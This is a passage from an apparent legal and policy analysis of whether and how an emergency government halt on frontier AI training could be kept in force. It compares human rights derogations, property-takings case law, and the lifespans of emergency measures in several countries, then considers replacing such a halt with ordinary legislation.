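The two positions are closer than they look, because the UN committee requires the measures to be temporary, whereas the detainees argued that the emergency itself had to be. A threat can outlast a particular response to it, as it did when Britain replaced detention with control orders that applied to citizens and foreigners alike. The two positions would still lead to different arguments in year three of a halt on AI training. Under the European judgment, the government could concentrate on showing that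 the halt was still proportionate. Before the UN committee, it would also have to show that it was trying to end the halt. That would be difficult if it had promised to resume training once the science of AI safety was ready but had done nothing to advance that science.

Britain lost the case instead because its law allowed only foreigners to be detained, even though the government had evidence that British citizens posed the same kind of threat. The judges found this discriminatory and therefore disproportionate. A halt that stopped foreign-owned developers but let British ones continue equally dangerous work would invite a similar objection.

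### Why a halt may need no derogation

A government may be able to avoid this dispute by not derogating. States derogate when they want to do something that human rights treaties normally forbid, such as detaining people without charge. A ban on frontier training mostly restricts what companies do with their chips, data and buildings. The Covenant does not protect property, and the European Convention's first protocol, which does, lets states "control the use of property in accordance with the general interest" even when there is no emergency.

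A ban that stopped researchers from publishing their methods would also restrict freedom of expression, but both treaties allow limits on expression for reasons such as public safety or public order. The UN Human Rights Committee distinguishes such limits from derogations. It thinks governments can generally manage a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident with ordinary restrictions on movement and assembly. A halt would be more likely to need a derogation if the government wanted to detain engineers without trial to keep them from working.

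Without a derogation, the government does not have to prove that AI threatens the life of the nation, and human rights law does not require the ban to be temporary. The ban must still have a legal basis and be proportionate, but in principle it could last for years.

If a legislature can ban frontier AI training in normal times without suspending anyone's rights, a government cannot claim that it needs emergency powers to suspend those rights. It can argue only that emergency powers are faster, which is a weaker reason in the third year of a halt than in the first week because the legislature has had time to act.

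### Property and compensation

The U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The government generally has to pay if it seizes a developer's chips, even for a short time, but if it forbids some uses of the chips, it has to pay only when the restriction is severe enough to count as a taking.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how long a temporary ban on land use can last before the government must compensate landowners. A regional agency had imposed two moratoria, of 24 and 8 months, on nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it wrote a plan to protect the water. The landowners argued that a ban on all economic use of land requires compensation, however short it is.

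The Court disagreed, by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a moratorium is sometimes a taking, but not always. Judges have to consider the property as a whole, including the years after the ban, and land recovers its value once the owners can build again. The majority also worried that having to pay for every delay would push officials to rush their plans or give up moratoria. Owners might then hurry to build before the new rules took effect.

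The majority accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," but declined to make that a rule, because the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed the 32 months. It treated duration as one important factor among several. The Court did not decide whether a series of short moratoria can add up to a permanent taking, which a developer would argue after many renewals. In dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist included later restrictions and counted almost six years. He pointed out that an earlier ban, which the Court had called permanent and treated as a taking, had lasted less than two years.

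The majority's reasoning about land does not apply well to AI chips. The average owner near Lake Tahoe waited 25 years between buying a plot and building on it, so the 32 months was about a tenth of the usual wait. If a chip is useful for five years, 32 months is more than half its useful life, and the value it loses in that time does not return when the ban ends. A half-trained model may also be worth nothing by then.

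But the chips would still have other uses under a training ban. Their owner could run existing models for customers or sell the chips to someone who would, so it would be hard to argue that the government had destroyed all their value. The Court's strictest rule covers only a total loss, so even a 95 percent fall in value would not trigger it. Developers would probably have to rely on a looser test, in which a court weighs the economic damage, what investors could reasonably have expected and the nature of the government's action. A developer that bought its chips before anyone proposed a halt would have a better claim than one that bought them during it.

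The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the government has struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, and in *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982) it found that Sweden had not. Stockholm had obtained permits to expropriate two properties but left the owners waiting for 23 years in one case and eight in the other, while separate orders banned new construction. Swedish law gave the owners no compensation for the wait and no way to have the permits reassessed at reasonable intervals. The court thought either safeguard might have made the burden acceptable.

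Seven years later, in a similar case, *Allan Jacobsson v. Sweden (No. 1)* (1989), the court was uneasy about the length of a building ban but found no breach of the owner's property rights. The authorities had first banned building on the plot, near Stockholm, in 1965, and they renewed the ban for one or two years at a time until 1987, with a few short gaps. Jacobsson had bought the plot in 1974, when a ban was already in force, and could go on living there. The authorities could grant exemptions, and they had to reconsider the need for the ban at each renewal. The court did rule against Sweden on another point, because Jacobsson had no way to challenge the ban before a court.

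Regular renewal could therefore help a government in a European property case, provided that someone reconsiders the ban each time. Britain's 30-day sets of regulations would give it more opportunities to do so than Spain's Congress kept when it approved a six-month extension. A government would be at greater risk of losing if it combined a long ban with a standing threat to confiscate the chips, since a similar combination harmed the Stockholm owners.

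Although the British Act allows confiscation without compensation, the regulations must also respect the European Convention, which usually requires the state to pay close to market value when it takes property outright. When the state only bans the use of property, compensation is one of the factors courts weigh, and it could become decisive if the ban lasts for years. Germany's nuclear operators, for example, won compensation for some of their losses from the government's early closure of their plants.

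### When nothing happens

If a halt succeeds, the minister will have no disaster to cite as evidence in Parliament, and by month twelve the test results that justified the first order will be a year old.

In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before it acts, and that a court should judge a derogation mainly by what the authorities knew when they made it. The court could also consider later information, and it noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be real. A successful halt would produce no such confirmation. If a court judged each British renewal by what the minister knew on that date, it would have to weigh the old evidence against everything people had learned since.

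A quiet year under a complete halt gives no evidence about how dangerous the halted models would be. Suppose the minister believed in March 2027 that there was a 20 percent chance that models above a certain level of capability would cause a catastrophe. If nobody trains such a model, the year should be quiet whether or not these models would cause a catastrophe, so the estimate stays at 20 percent.

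That changes if the halt is incomplete. Suppose a foreign developer trains a model above that level and runs it for a year without serious harm, and that a real danger would have had a one-in-two chance of showing itself by then. The minister's estimate should fall from 20 percent to about 11 percent. If a British government cites harm from foreign models as evidence of danger, it must also count the absence of harm as evidence against it.

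Supporters of a long halt can reply that the risk depends on what a model can do, not on how long ago its training stopped. A checkpoint stored for three years is as dangerous when released as it was when training stopped. Finishing its training may also be easier, because algorithms have improved and chips are cheaper. But researchers may have learned to control such a model, which would make the same capability less risky. The minister has to ask what would happen if training restarted tomorrow with current algorithms and safeguards.

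This argument is a good reply on necessity, but a danger that never passes is harder to call urgent. A critic could also fairly object that the argument would justify a halt of any length. The minister can answer that objection only with evidence that could have counted either for or against the halt.

Some of the evidence could come from evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. The weights in a stored checkpoint do not change, but people find better ways to use them, such as giving the model new software tools. If experts repeat the March tests in November and the same checkpoint can now break into systems it could not break into before, the danger has grown without any further training. If the experts try hard and find nothing, the minister has a reason to narrow the ban.

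Incidents can also supply new evidence, because existing models stay in use during a halt on training. Another episode like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would suggest that developers still cannot control the agents they have, though it would be only indirect evidence about larger models. Research results could matter as much. Ministers could use a new estimate of the computing power needed to reach a dangerous capability to check whether their threshold is still right. If a safety method failed on small models, they would have little reason to let training of large ones resume.

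Whoever chooses the tests can bias the results, and a government that wants to renew the ban will be tempted to publish only the alarming ones. Ministers could reduce suspicion of this by announcing at each renewal which findings would lead them to relax the ban at the next. They would also have to exempt safety testing from the ban, because otherwise nobody could lawfully run the tests and the February 2028 statement would have to rely on results from the previous March.

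## How long emergency measures have lasted in practice

A ban could run for years despite failing these legal tests if nobody challenged it in court, or lapse despite passing them if the government lost a vote. Supporters of a pause who worry that emergency measures end too soon to sustain it can point to real cases, and so can civil libertarians who worry that such measures never end.

### American emergencies that outlive their causes

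In November 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis and blocked Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has continued the emergency (Little, 2025). The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a table dated 24 June, lists the latest continuation as 5 November 2025, almost 46 years after Carter's declaration.

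The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number of active US national emergencies at 48 in August 2025, up from around 40 that January. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). In March 2026 he also continued a second Iran emergency, from 1995, for another year (Federal Register, 2026).

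A count of active emergencies makes emergency measures look more durable than they are, because it leaves out emergencies that have ended and because a declaration can outlive the restrictions made under it. In April 1980, President Carter banned further transactions with Iran. The Brennan Center notes that an order of 19 January 1981, nine months later, revoked those prohibitions but left the emergency in effect. A lasting pause on AI training would require the ban itself to stay in force, not just the declaration.

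Congress has seldom tried to end an emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no public record that Congress or its committees met between 1980 and 2005 to discuss ending one. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. In 2019, Congress passed two resolutions, six months apart, to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both. The Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override the second veto fell short of the required two-thirds.

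Congress succeeded once, in ending the Covid-19 emergency. The Senate voted to end it by 48 to 47 in March 2022 and by 62 to 36 in November, but the House had suspended its fast-track procedure for such resolutions and took up neither. After Republicans won control of the House, it passed a new resolution by 229 to 197, and the Senate agreed by 68 to 23. President Biden signed it on 10 April 2023, just over three years after the emergency began, so Congress did not have to override a veto.

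Members show much less interest in ending emergencies that mainly restrict foreigners. In July 2023 the House voted on five resolutions to end emergencies that authorize sanctions related to Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. None got more than 30 votes.

The votes have been closer where Americans bear the cost. In 2025 a resolution to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs failed in the Senate, which then voted 50 to 49 to rule out a second vote on it, according to PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 49* (2025). A resolution to end the emergency over energy supply failed by 47 to 51 (PolicySoup's *S.J. Res. 71* (2025)). The Speaker of the House blocked a vote on ending the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada for most of a year, according to CFR's *The House Votes to Rein In Trump’s Canada Tariffs*. The House passed the resolution to end it on 11 February 2026 and sent it to a Senate committee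 the next day (Congress Docket's *H.J.Res. 72* (2025)). Eight days after that, before the resolution had become law, the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs.

In September 2026, the president imposed new tariffs on Canada under a nearly century-old law that does not let individual senators force a vote (Everett, 2026, *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs*). The right to a vote on ending an emergency therefore did not help the tariffs' opponents.

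### Two years by ministerial notice

South Africa's constitution requires a vote of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency. In March 2020 the government responded to Covid-19 by declaring a national state of disaster instead, under an ordinary statute, the Disaster Management Act 2002. It was due to lapse on 15 June 2020, but the Act lets a minister extend it, and the minister, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, did so repeatedly (BusinessTech's *South Africa’s state of disaster extended as it passes the two-year mark* (2022)). The last notice, the South African government's *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2022), moved the end date from 15 March to 15 April 2022.

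A state of emergency under the constitution would have needed eight extensions to last as long as the state of disaster did, and seven of them would have required 240 votes out of 400. The governing African National Congress then had 230 seats. Under the Disaster Management Act, the government needed only the minister's signature to extend the state of disaster. Cilliers Brink, an opposition spokesman, complained that neither the declaration nor the regulations had to come before Parliament, and that the minister could roll the declaration over "again and again by stroke of ministerial pen" (Brink (2023), in *Address by DA Shadow Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs*).

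Pieter Groenewald, the leader of a small opposition party, tried to change this with a bill that would have let only legislatures extend states of disaster. A parliamentary committee rejected it by majority vote on 15 March 2022, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2022). BusinessTech reported the minister's last extension the same day. The majority argued that extending a state of disaster is an executive function, so a legislature that took it over would violate the separation of powers (SAnews' *CoGTA committee votes against proposed Disaster Management Amendment Bill*). Brink blamed the African National Congress's majority.

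The government ended the state of disaster on 4 April 2022, after 750 days and eleven days before it was due to lapse. By then the threat had shrunk. Daily deaths had averaged as many as 420 during the July 2021 wave but did not exceed 12 in the final week, according to South African government figures. Dlamini-Zuma said the Act "cannot be used permanently" but warned that the cabinet would return to it if infections rose enough, according to SAnews' *Minister urges care to prevent return to National State of Disaster* (2022). Rules on masks, gatherings and travel continued for 30 days while the health ministry worked on new regulations.

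The South African case partly supports both fears. Monthly deadlines did little to restrain a minister who could extend them alone. But the state of disaster did end, while the party that had defended the power to prolong it was still in government.

### Nine days in Canada

Canada's Emergencies Act had been law for more than thirty years before any government used it. In January and February 2022 protesters, many of them opposed to Covid-19 restrictions, filled central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency. It banned some assemblies, prohibited support for people taking part in them and directed banks to freeze assets (Bronskill, 2026).

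Canada's House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151 (*Vote No. 32*, 2022). Justin Trudeau's minority Liberal government relied on the New Democrats, whose leader, Jagmeet Singh, said his party would withdraw its support as soon as it thought the measures were no longer necessary (CHEK News, *House of Commons passes Emergencies Act motion after fractious debate*). The vote would have kept the powers in force until mid-March at the latest.

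The measures lasted two more days. On the morning of 23 February, the Senate was still debating whether to confirm the emergency (Senate of Canada, *Debates of the Senate* (2022)), and Trudeau revoked it that day (Lynnwood Times (2022)). Singh's condition and the unfinished Senate debate gave the government reasons to stop early. Police had also cleared Ottawa's streets by then, which was another reason to stop. Nobody can tell from this one case which mattered more.

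The court case has lasted far longer than the emergency. A commission of inquiry concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the legal standard. A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision on 16 January 2026 in *2026 FCA 6*. The appeal court held that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a national emergency as the Act defines it, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. It also found breaches of freedom of expression and of the right against unreasonable searches.

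The Supreme Court of Canada could overturn that ruling, as it agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal. Even the CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement from the civil liberties association that won in the lower court, accepts that the powers are "necessary in extreme circumstances." If the ruling stands, a Canadian government that wanted to halt a training run would have to show why other laws were not enough. This might be easier than it was for the convoy, because the police already had laws against blocking roads but are less likely to have one against finishing a training run.

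### What scholars have learned about temporary laws

*Temporary Legislation* (2007), by the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen, sets out the best-known theory of temporary laws. A temporary law may be easier to pass than a permanent one, because legislators who have doubts know it will end and can learn more before they vote on it again. But its supporters must win that second vote to keep it. The theory does not estimate how often temporary measures survive.

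The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared emergency constitutions statistically across many countries. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that the more advantages an emergency constitution gives the executive, the more people die in a natural disaster of a given severity. They had expected the opposite. They find it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Other differences between countries might account for the pattern, and the study measures deaths rather than how long emergencies last. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that a government with wider emergency powers will use them well.

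Research on parliaments during Covid-19 gives some support to the same worry. Israel Waismel-Manor, Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov and colleagues surveyed legislatures in 159 countries during the first wave and found no link between how severe a country's outbreak was and how much its legislature's work was limited. They studied whether parliaments kept working, which is only part of what a renewal vote requires. In Britain, the Commons did keep voting, and agreed to continue the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021.

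Counter-terrorism laws provide a longer record. The legal scholar John Ip examined their sunset clauses in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), and their histories vary a good deal. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974. Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for 26 years, until a permanent statute replaced it, although Labour voted against renewal for part of that time.

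After the attacks of 2001, Canada's Parliament gave the police new powers to arrest people preventively and to compel testimony. Both powers were to expire after about five years unless both Houses extended them. The police hardly used them. In February 2007 a minority Conservative government asked the Commons for an extension and lost by 159 votes to 124. Liberals, whose party had created the powers, were among those who voted no. Parliament restored the powers in 2013.

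Three American surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020. The House and Senate each voted by a wide margin to extend them, but they passed different versions and never agreed on one text.

Bar-Siman-Tov has also written about temporary legislation in Israel as a possible form of experiment, in which lawmakers try a rule, collect evidence and then decide whether to keep it. Israel's most disputed temporary law shows that the final vote may depend on something other than the evidence. The law barred most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza from living in Israel with their Israeli spouses. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed it in 2003 for one year and kept extending it for almost 18 years. In July 2021 an extension failed on a 59–59 tie because Benjamin Netanyahu's party, which supported the policy, voted no to embarrass the new government. The Knesset passed a similar law eight months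 later.

### What seems to decide whether a measure survives

| Measure | How long it lasted | What it took to continue | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Iran emergency of 1979 | Nearly 46 years by its November 2025 renewal | A yearly notice from the president | Still in force after that renewal |
| US Covid-19 emergency | 3 years | A yearly notice from the president | Congress voted to end it and the president signed |
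| South Africa's state of disaster | 750 days | A notice from a minister | The government ended it |
| Canada's public order emergency | 9 days | Confirmation by both Houses | The government revoked it |
| Britain's temporary terrorism law of 1974 | 26 years | Regular votes in Parliament | A permanent statute replaced it |
| Canada's police powers of 2001 | 5 years | A vote in both Houses | The Commons refused to extend them |
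| Israel's temporary law of 2003 | Almost 18 years | Repeated votes in the Knesset | A tied vote, then a new law |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely a measure is to last. They do suggest some reasons why certain measures last and others do not.

How long an emergency measure lasts depends most clearly on who has to act. Where the executive can renew a measure alone, the legislature almost never ends it, so it continues until the executive no longer wants it. The Preamble describes a bill from a Republican and a Democrat, the ARTICLE ONE Act, that would reverse this for American emergencies by ending each one after 30 days unless Congress extended it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. The *Article One Act* (2026), in the June 2026 text from Rep. Roy's office, would likewise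 end an emergency unless Congress enacted a resolution to renew it.

A measure that needs a vote can still last a long time, as the British and Israeli laws show, but the vote exposes it to party politics. A minority government has to keep its partners' support, and they may set conditions, as Singh did. Governments with weak control of parliament lost the Canadian vote of 2007 and the Israeli vote of 2021, and in each case some of the decisive votes came from a party that had once supported the measure.

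How long a measure lasts also depends on who bears its burden. American sanctions fall mostly on foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, and the five failed resolutions of July 2023 suggest that members of Congress feel little pressure to lift them. Organised interests can also keep a temporary measure in force. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The companies that received the credit had good reason to ask for each extension.

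A visible threat makes emergency measures easier to renew, but people can also see when it has passed. South Africa's government could cite falling deaths when it ended the state of disaster, and people in Ottawa could see that the trucks had left. When a threat is harder to observe, there is more room to argue for or against renewal. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Trump extended the energy emergency for a year in January 2026 without further explanation, while his administration was obstructing wind power, which would have added to the supply.

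### How a halt on AI training compares

Nobody has yet kept frontier training stopped under emergency law, so applying these cases to a halt is inference. The main reason to expect a halt to be fragile is its cost, much of which would fall directly on a small number of very rich firms. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The public would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but each person's share of that benefit is hard to see, while developers would know how much each idle month cost them.

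Firms like these could also lobby at every renewal. If they lost in April, they could try again in May with the same staff and much the same arguments, while the government would have to win every time. They might be able to end the pause without persuading a majority that AI was safe, by getting one chamber to insist on an exemption that the other would not accept, as happened with the American surveillance powers.

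AI companies could also challenge a pause in court. Diamond reports that five courts blocked the Trump administration's attempt to halt offshore wind construction, despite its claims about national security. The comparison is imperfect, because a judge who doubts that a wind farm threatens the country may take a dangerous AI model more seriously. But companies with expensive projects under way can afford to fight a halt as soon as it begins, whereas the Canadian protesters won in court years too late to affect the measures used against them.

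The industry might not be united in its opposition. Firms could still earn money from existing models during a halt on training, and a company with the best model might welcome a rule that stopped its rivals from overtaking it. Amodei and many employees of frontier companies already want ways to slow down, though they have not asked for a halt. A government could make renewal easier by keeping the support of some of these firms. It would probably have to offer them favourable terms, which would give the other firms a better case in court.

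Chip makers, power companies, construction firms and the places that host data centres would also lose business, and some of them have more local political influence than an AI laboratory. So opposition could extend beyond AI developers. Covid-19 restrictions also hurt a wide range of people and businesses and still won large majorities in the Commons, but voters could see that people were dying. A serious AI incident might do more to win the next vote on renewing a training halt than any amount of testing.

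Under a law like Britain's, the fear that a halt would end too soon seems the better founded of the two fears. A government with a large majority might keep a halt going for a year or more after a recent disaster. But I would not expect the record of British terrorism laws to be much of a guide to what would happen after an election or a change of leader, or once the public had lost interest, because no industry was losing billions while Parliament renewed those laws.

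Under American law, the emergency declaration could easily outlast the pause on training. A president under pressure from developers could exempt one company after another and renew the emergency every year without having to announce that the pause was over. Supporters would then have lost the pause, even though the permanent emergency that critics would object to remained in place.

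## Replacing an emergency halt with ordinary legislation

A government can pass a statute to replace the emergency order, which keeps the halt from ending too soon without extending the emergency indefinitely. The statute has to be in force before the order lapses, and a bill that wins every vote in parliament can still miss that deadline.

Suppose the British ministers who banned frontier training on 1 March 2027 tell their lawyers that week to draft an AI bill. They introduce it on 10 May, and it receives royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 20 July. British statutes normally take effect at least two months after royal assent so that people can prepare, which here means 20 September. Ministers need seven sets of emergency regulations to keep the ban in force until then.

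Now suppose ministers make and lay the sixth set on 29 July and the Lords do not approve it, perhaps because members think the new statute has settled the matter. The ban lapses at the end of 4 August, and for the next 46 days no law forbids frontier training. The developer whose run still needed 30 days resumes from its checkpoint on 5 August and finishes on 3 September. When the statute takes effect, the model that alarmed the government already exists, and copies may be abroad.

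Drafters can avoid a gap between the emergency regulations and the statute by making the statute take effect on the day of royal assent. But a new regulator needs months to hire staff and write its rules, so the Act would also need a temporary ban that applies until the regulator is ready. The ban would also be somewhat safer from legal challenge, because British courts can strike down emergency regulations but not an Act of Parliament. If a gap has already opened, the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for training that was lawful at the time, though Parliament could still stop them from using or selling the model.

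### The Swiss six-month rule

No British law obliges ministers to start work on a bill. In the 2004 debate, the minister said only that the government could introduce one. Switzerland gives its government, the Federal Council, a deadline for doing so. The Council can issue emergency ordinances against serious threats to public order or security. Under Article 7d of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997), such an ordinance ends after six months unless the Council has sent parliament a bill to replace it. It also ends if parliament rejects the bill, or when the new law comes into force.

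The Swiss Federal Assembly added this article in December 2010. According to the Swiss Federal Council's report on emergency law, *Anwendung von Notrecht* (2024), parliament wanted more control after the government used emergency powers when the airline Swissair stopped flying in 2001 and when the bank UBS needed rescuing in 2008. Before the change, an emergency ban could last much longer. The Federal Council banned al-Qaeda by ordinance in November 2001 and extended the ordinance three times, so the ban lasted ten years without a statute.

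The government meets the deadline by sending the bill, even if parliament has not passed it. During Covid-19, the Federal Council decided on 8 April 2020 to seek a statute. It held a three-week consultation in June and July and sent the bill to parliament on 12 August. Parliament passed it on 25 September. Several emergency ordinances dated from 20 March, so if the rule had required a finished law, they would have lapsed about five days before parliament passed the statute.

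The Federal Council came closer to missing the deadline the next time. On 16 March 2023 it issued an ordinance to support the rescue of the bank Credit Suisse, and it sent parliament the bill on 6 September, ten days before the deadline. The main measure was a state guarantee for emergency loans to banks. In 2026 the Swiss Bankers Association was still calling for a law to provide such a guarantee, in *Mammoth project enters next phase*.

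Article 7d therefore gives the government a deadline for sending parliament a bill, but gives parliament no deadline for deciding on it. A Swiss halt on AI training that began on 1 March 2027 could continue past 1 September if the Federal Council had sent a bill by then, although the constitution would still require the emergency ordinance to have a time limit. Developers would have to fight one large vote instead of one every month, and the halt would end at once if they won.

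A vote can also come too late to change anything. In April 2023 the lower house twice rejected the guarantees for the Credit Suisse rescue, but the votes had no legal effect because the government had already committed itself, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council discusses outcome of extraordinary session* (2023). The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *UBS takeover of Credit Suisse* (2024) states that individual measures taken under an emergency ordinance continue to apply after the ordinance expires. A training ban is more vulnerable to expiry than a guarantee, since it has no effect once it lapses.

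The replacement law may also leave most of the rules to the executive. Some Swiss scholars called the Covid-19 Act a blank law because it mostly authorised the Federal Council to go on making rules. A hurried AI statute might likewise do little more than authorise a regulator to stop training runs. The underlying difficulty, according to the Federal Council, is that parliament perpetuates the emergency rules if it copies a whole emergency ordinance into a statute, but if it copies only part, the government will probably have to use emergency powers again in the next crisis.

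### Germany's nuclear moratorium

Germany has come closest to halting part of an industry first and legislating afterwards. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant and caused a meltdown. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months. On 15 March she and the premiers of the states with reactors agreed to shut down the seven oldest for the same period while experts reviewed the safety of all 17. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already offline.

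The states ordered the shutdowns at the federal environment ministry's request, without a declaration of emergency. They used section 19 of the Atomic Energy Act, a standing power to stop a plant temporarily if it breaks the law or may endanger people. Nothing about the German reactors had changed that week, but the ministry argued that Fukushima had raised a suspicion of danger and that a suspicion was enough. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, objected that a government cannot suspend a statute that parliament has passed.

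The energy company RWE shut down its Biblis A reactor on 18 March and sued over the shutdown order on 1 April. Under German procedure the lawsuit suspended the order, so RWE could have restarted the reactor while it waited for a ruling, but it chose not to. E.ON and EnBW, which also had to shut down reactors, did not sue over the orders at the time.

In mid-May the safety review by the Reactor Safety Commission, the government's expert advisers, found the plants more robust in important respects than Fukushima had been, so it did not make a strong case for closing them. But on 30 May an ethics commission that Merkel had appointed recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. The governing parties introduced a bill on 6 June, and the Bundestag, the lower house, passed it on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. The law took effect on 6 August, closing eight reactors for good and setting closure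 dates up to 2022 for the other nine.

The three-month orders had run out in mid-June, about seven weeks before the statute took effect, but none of the reactors restarted. Restarting would have given their owners a few weeks of electricity sales, but it would have put them in conflict with a government that was about to decide the future of their business.

In February 2013 the Hessian Higher Administrative Court ruled that the orders against RWE's two Biblis reactors had been unlawful. The state ministry had not given RWE a hearing and had not shown that the conditions of section 19 were met. The Federal Administrative Court let the judgment stand that December, when the statute had already kept Biblis closed for more than two years.

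The order cost taxpayers little. In 2016 courts in Bonn and Hanover dismissed claims by EnBW and E.ON, largely because the companies had not challenged the orders when they received them. The statute cost much more. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it but required compensation for some electricity that operators could no longer produce, and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. The court found the government's first compensation law inadequate, and in March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

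### From reactors to training runs

A government planning an AI halt could take some encouragement from the German case. The orders had a weak legal basis, but they kept the reactors off long enough for parliament to act, and the courts took almost two years to rule against them. The orders also relied heavily on the companies' cooperation. RWE obeyed an order that its own lawsuit had suspended, and then every operator kept its reactors off during the seven-week gap.

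AI developers would gain much more from such a gap than a utility would. A utility that restarts a reactor for seven weeks sells seven weeks of electricity, and the government can still close the reactor afterwards. A developer that needs 30 more days of training could finish its model during the gap and keep it. It could also do much of its research during the halt and catch up later, whereas a reactor cannot make up the production it loses while idle.

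Before the crisis, Germany also had nuclear regulators, a licensing system and a 2002 phase-out law that it could partly revive. The new statute could list every reactor with its closing date. Nobody can list training runs that developers have not yet planned, so an AI statute needs a definition that will still work after algorithms improve. Britain and the United States also have no equivalent of section 19 for AI, so an order against developers would probably have to rest on broader emergency powers. Developers would have good reason to challenge such an order immediately.

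Political conditions were also more favourable than they would likely be for a preventive AI halt. People had seen explosions at Fukushima on television, and the governing parties and most of the opposition voted for the bill.

In this case, Germany had to compensate companies for some investments because its own law had encouraged them a few months earlier. A government that subsidises data centres for frontier training one year and bans the training the next might face a similar claim, even if the ban is otherwise lawful. It is therefore safest for a government to warn investors about a possible halt before they build.

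### France and Victoria

France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017. Some of its powers continued from that day under an ordinary anti-terrorism statute, which the president had signed two days earlier.

The statute softened the emergency powers. Under the emergency, the interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to 12 hours a day. Under the new law, the area of confinement had to be at least as large as the person's municipality. The police now needed a judge's permission to search homes, where an official's order had been enough before. These powers, along with powers to set up security zones and close places of worship, were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021.

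Civil libertarians cite this case as evidence that emergency powers gradually become part of ordinary law. For supporters of a pause, it shows that a government can replace emergency powers with a statute without a gap, provided it still has the votes to extend the emergency while parliament works on the statute. One concession was that the new powers were weaker. An AI halt might be weakened in the same way, for example from a complete ban to a rule that developers need permission for each large run.

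When the government of the Australian state of Victoria declared a state of emergency over Covid-19 on 16 March 2020, the law limited its total length to six months. Parliament raised the limit to 12 months in September 2020, by a single vote in the upper house, and to 21 months the following March, which made 15 December 2021 the last possible day.

Ministers introduced a dedicated pandemic law on 26 October 2021, and the upper house passed it on 2 December by 20 votes to 18. The new regime took effect on 15 December, as the old one expired. It let the state premier declare a pandemic for four weeks and extend the declaration by up to three months at a time, with no limit on the total duration. In return, the government had to publish its health advice and human rights reasoning, and a parliamentary committee could recommend striking down individual orders. The declaration ended in October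 2022.

Victoria's cap on the length of an emergency did force the government to legislate, as defenders of caps hope. But parliament extended the cap twice before passing a replacement law, and that law had no cap. If the September 2020 extension had received one vote fewer, the emergency would have ended that month with no pandemic law ready to take over.

### How long laws take

The table below counts from the day the bill was introduced or, for the European Union, from the Commission's proposal. The last column shows how many sets of 30-day regulations a British minister would need to cover that time.

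| Law | From introduction to law | Sets of regulations |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 | 3 days (14–17 July 2014) | 1 |
| UK, Coronavirus Act 2020 | 6 days (19–25 March 2020) | 1 |
| UK, Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 | 32 days (12 November–14 December 2001) | 2 |
| Switzerland, Covid-19 Act | 44 days (12 August–25 September 2020) | 2 |
| Germany, nuclear phase-out | 61 days (6 June–6 August 2011) | 3 |
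| France, anti-terrorism law | 130 days (22 June–30 October 2017) | 5 |
| EU, AI Act | 1,198 days (21 April 2021–1 August 2024) | 40 |

These figures leave out the time it took to write the bills. They also make legislating look faster than it usually is, because most of the laws responded to a crisis that voters could see. AI legislation has so far moved much more slowly. The EU's original proposal for its AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so the EU had to rework it during negotiations after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Act then gave developers of these models another year to prepare after it took effect.

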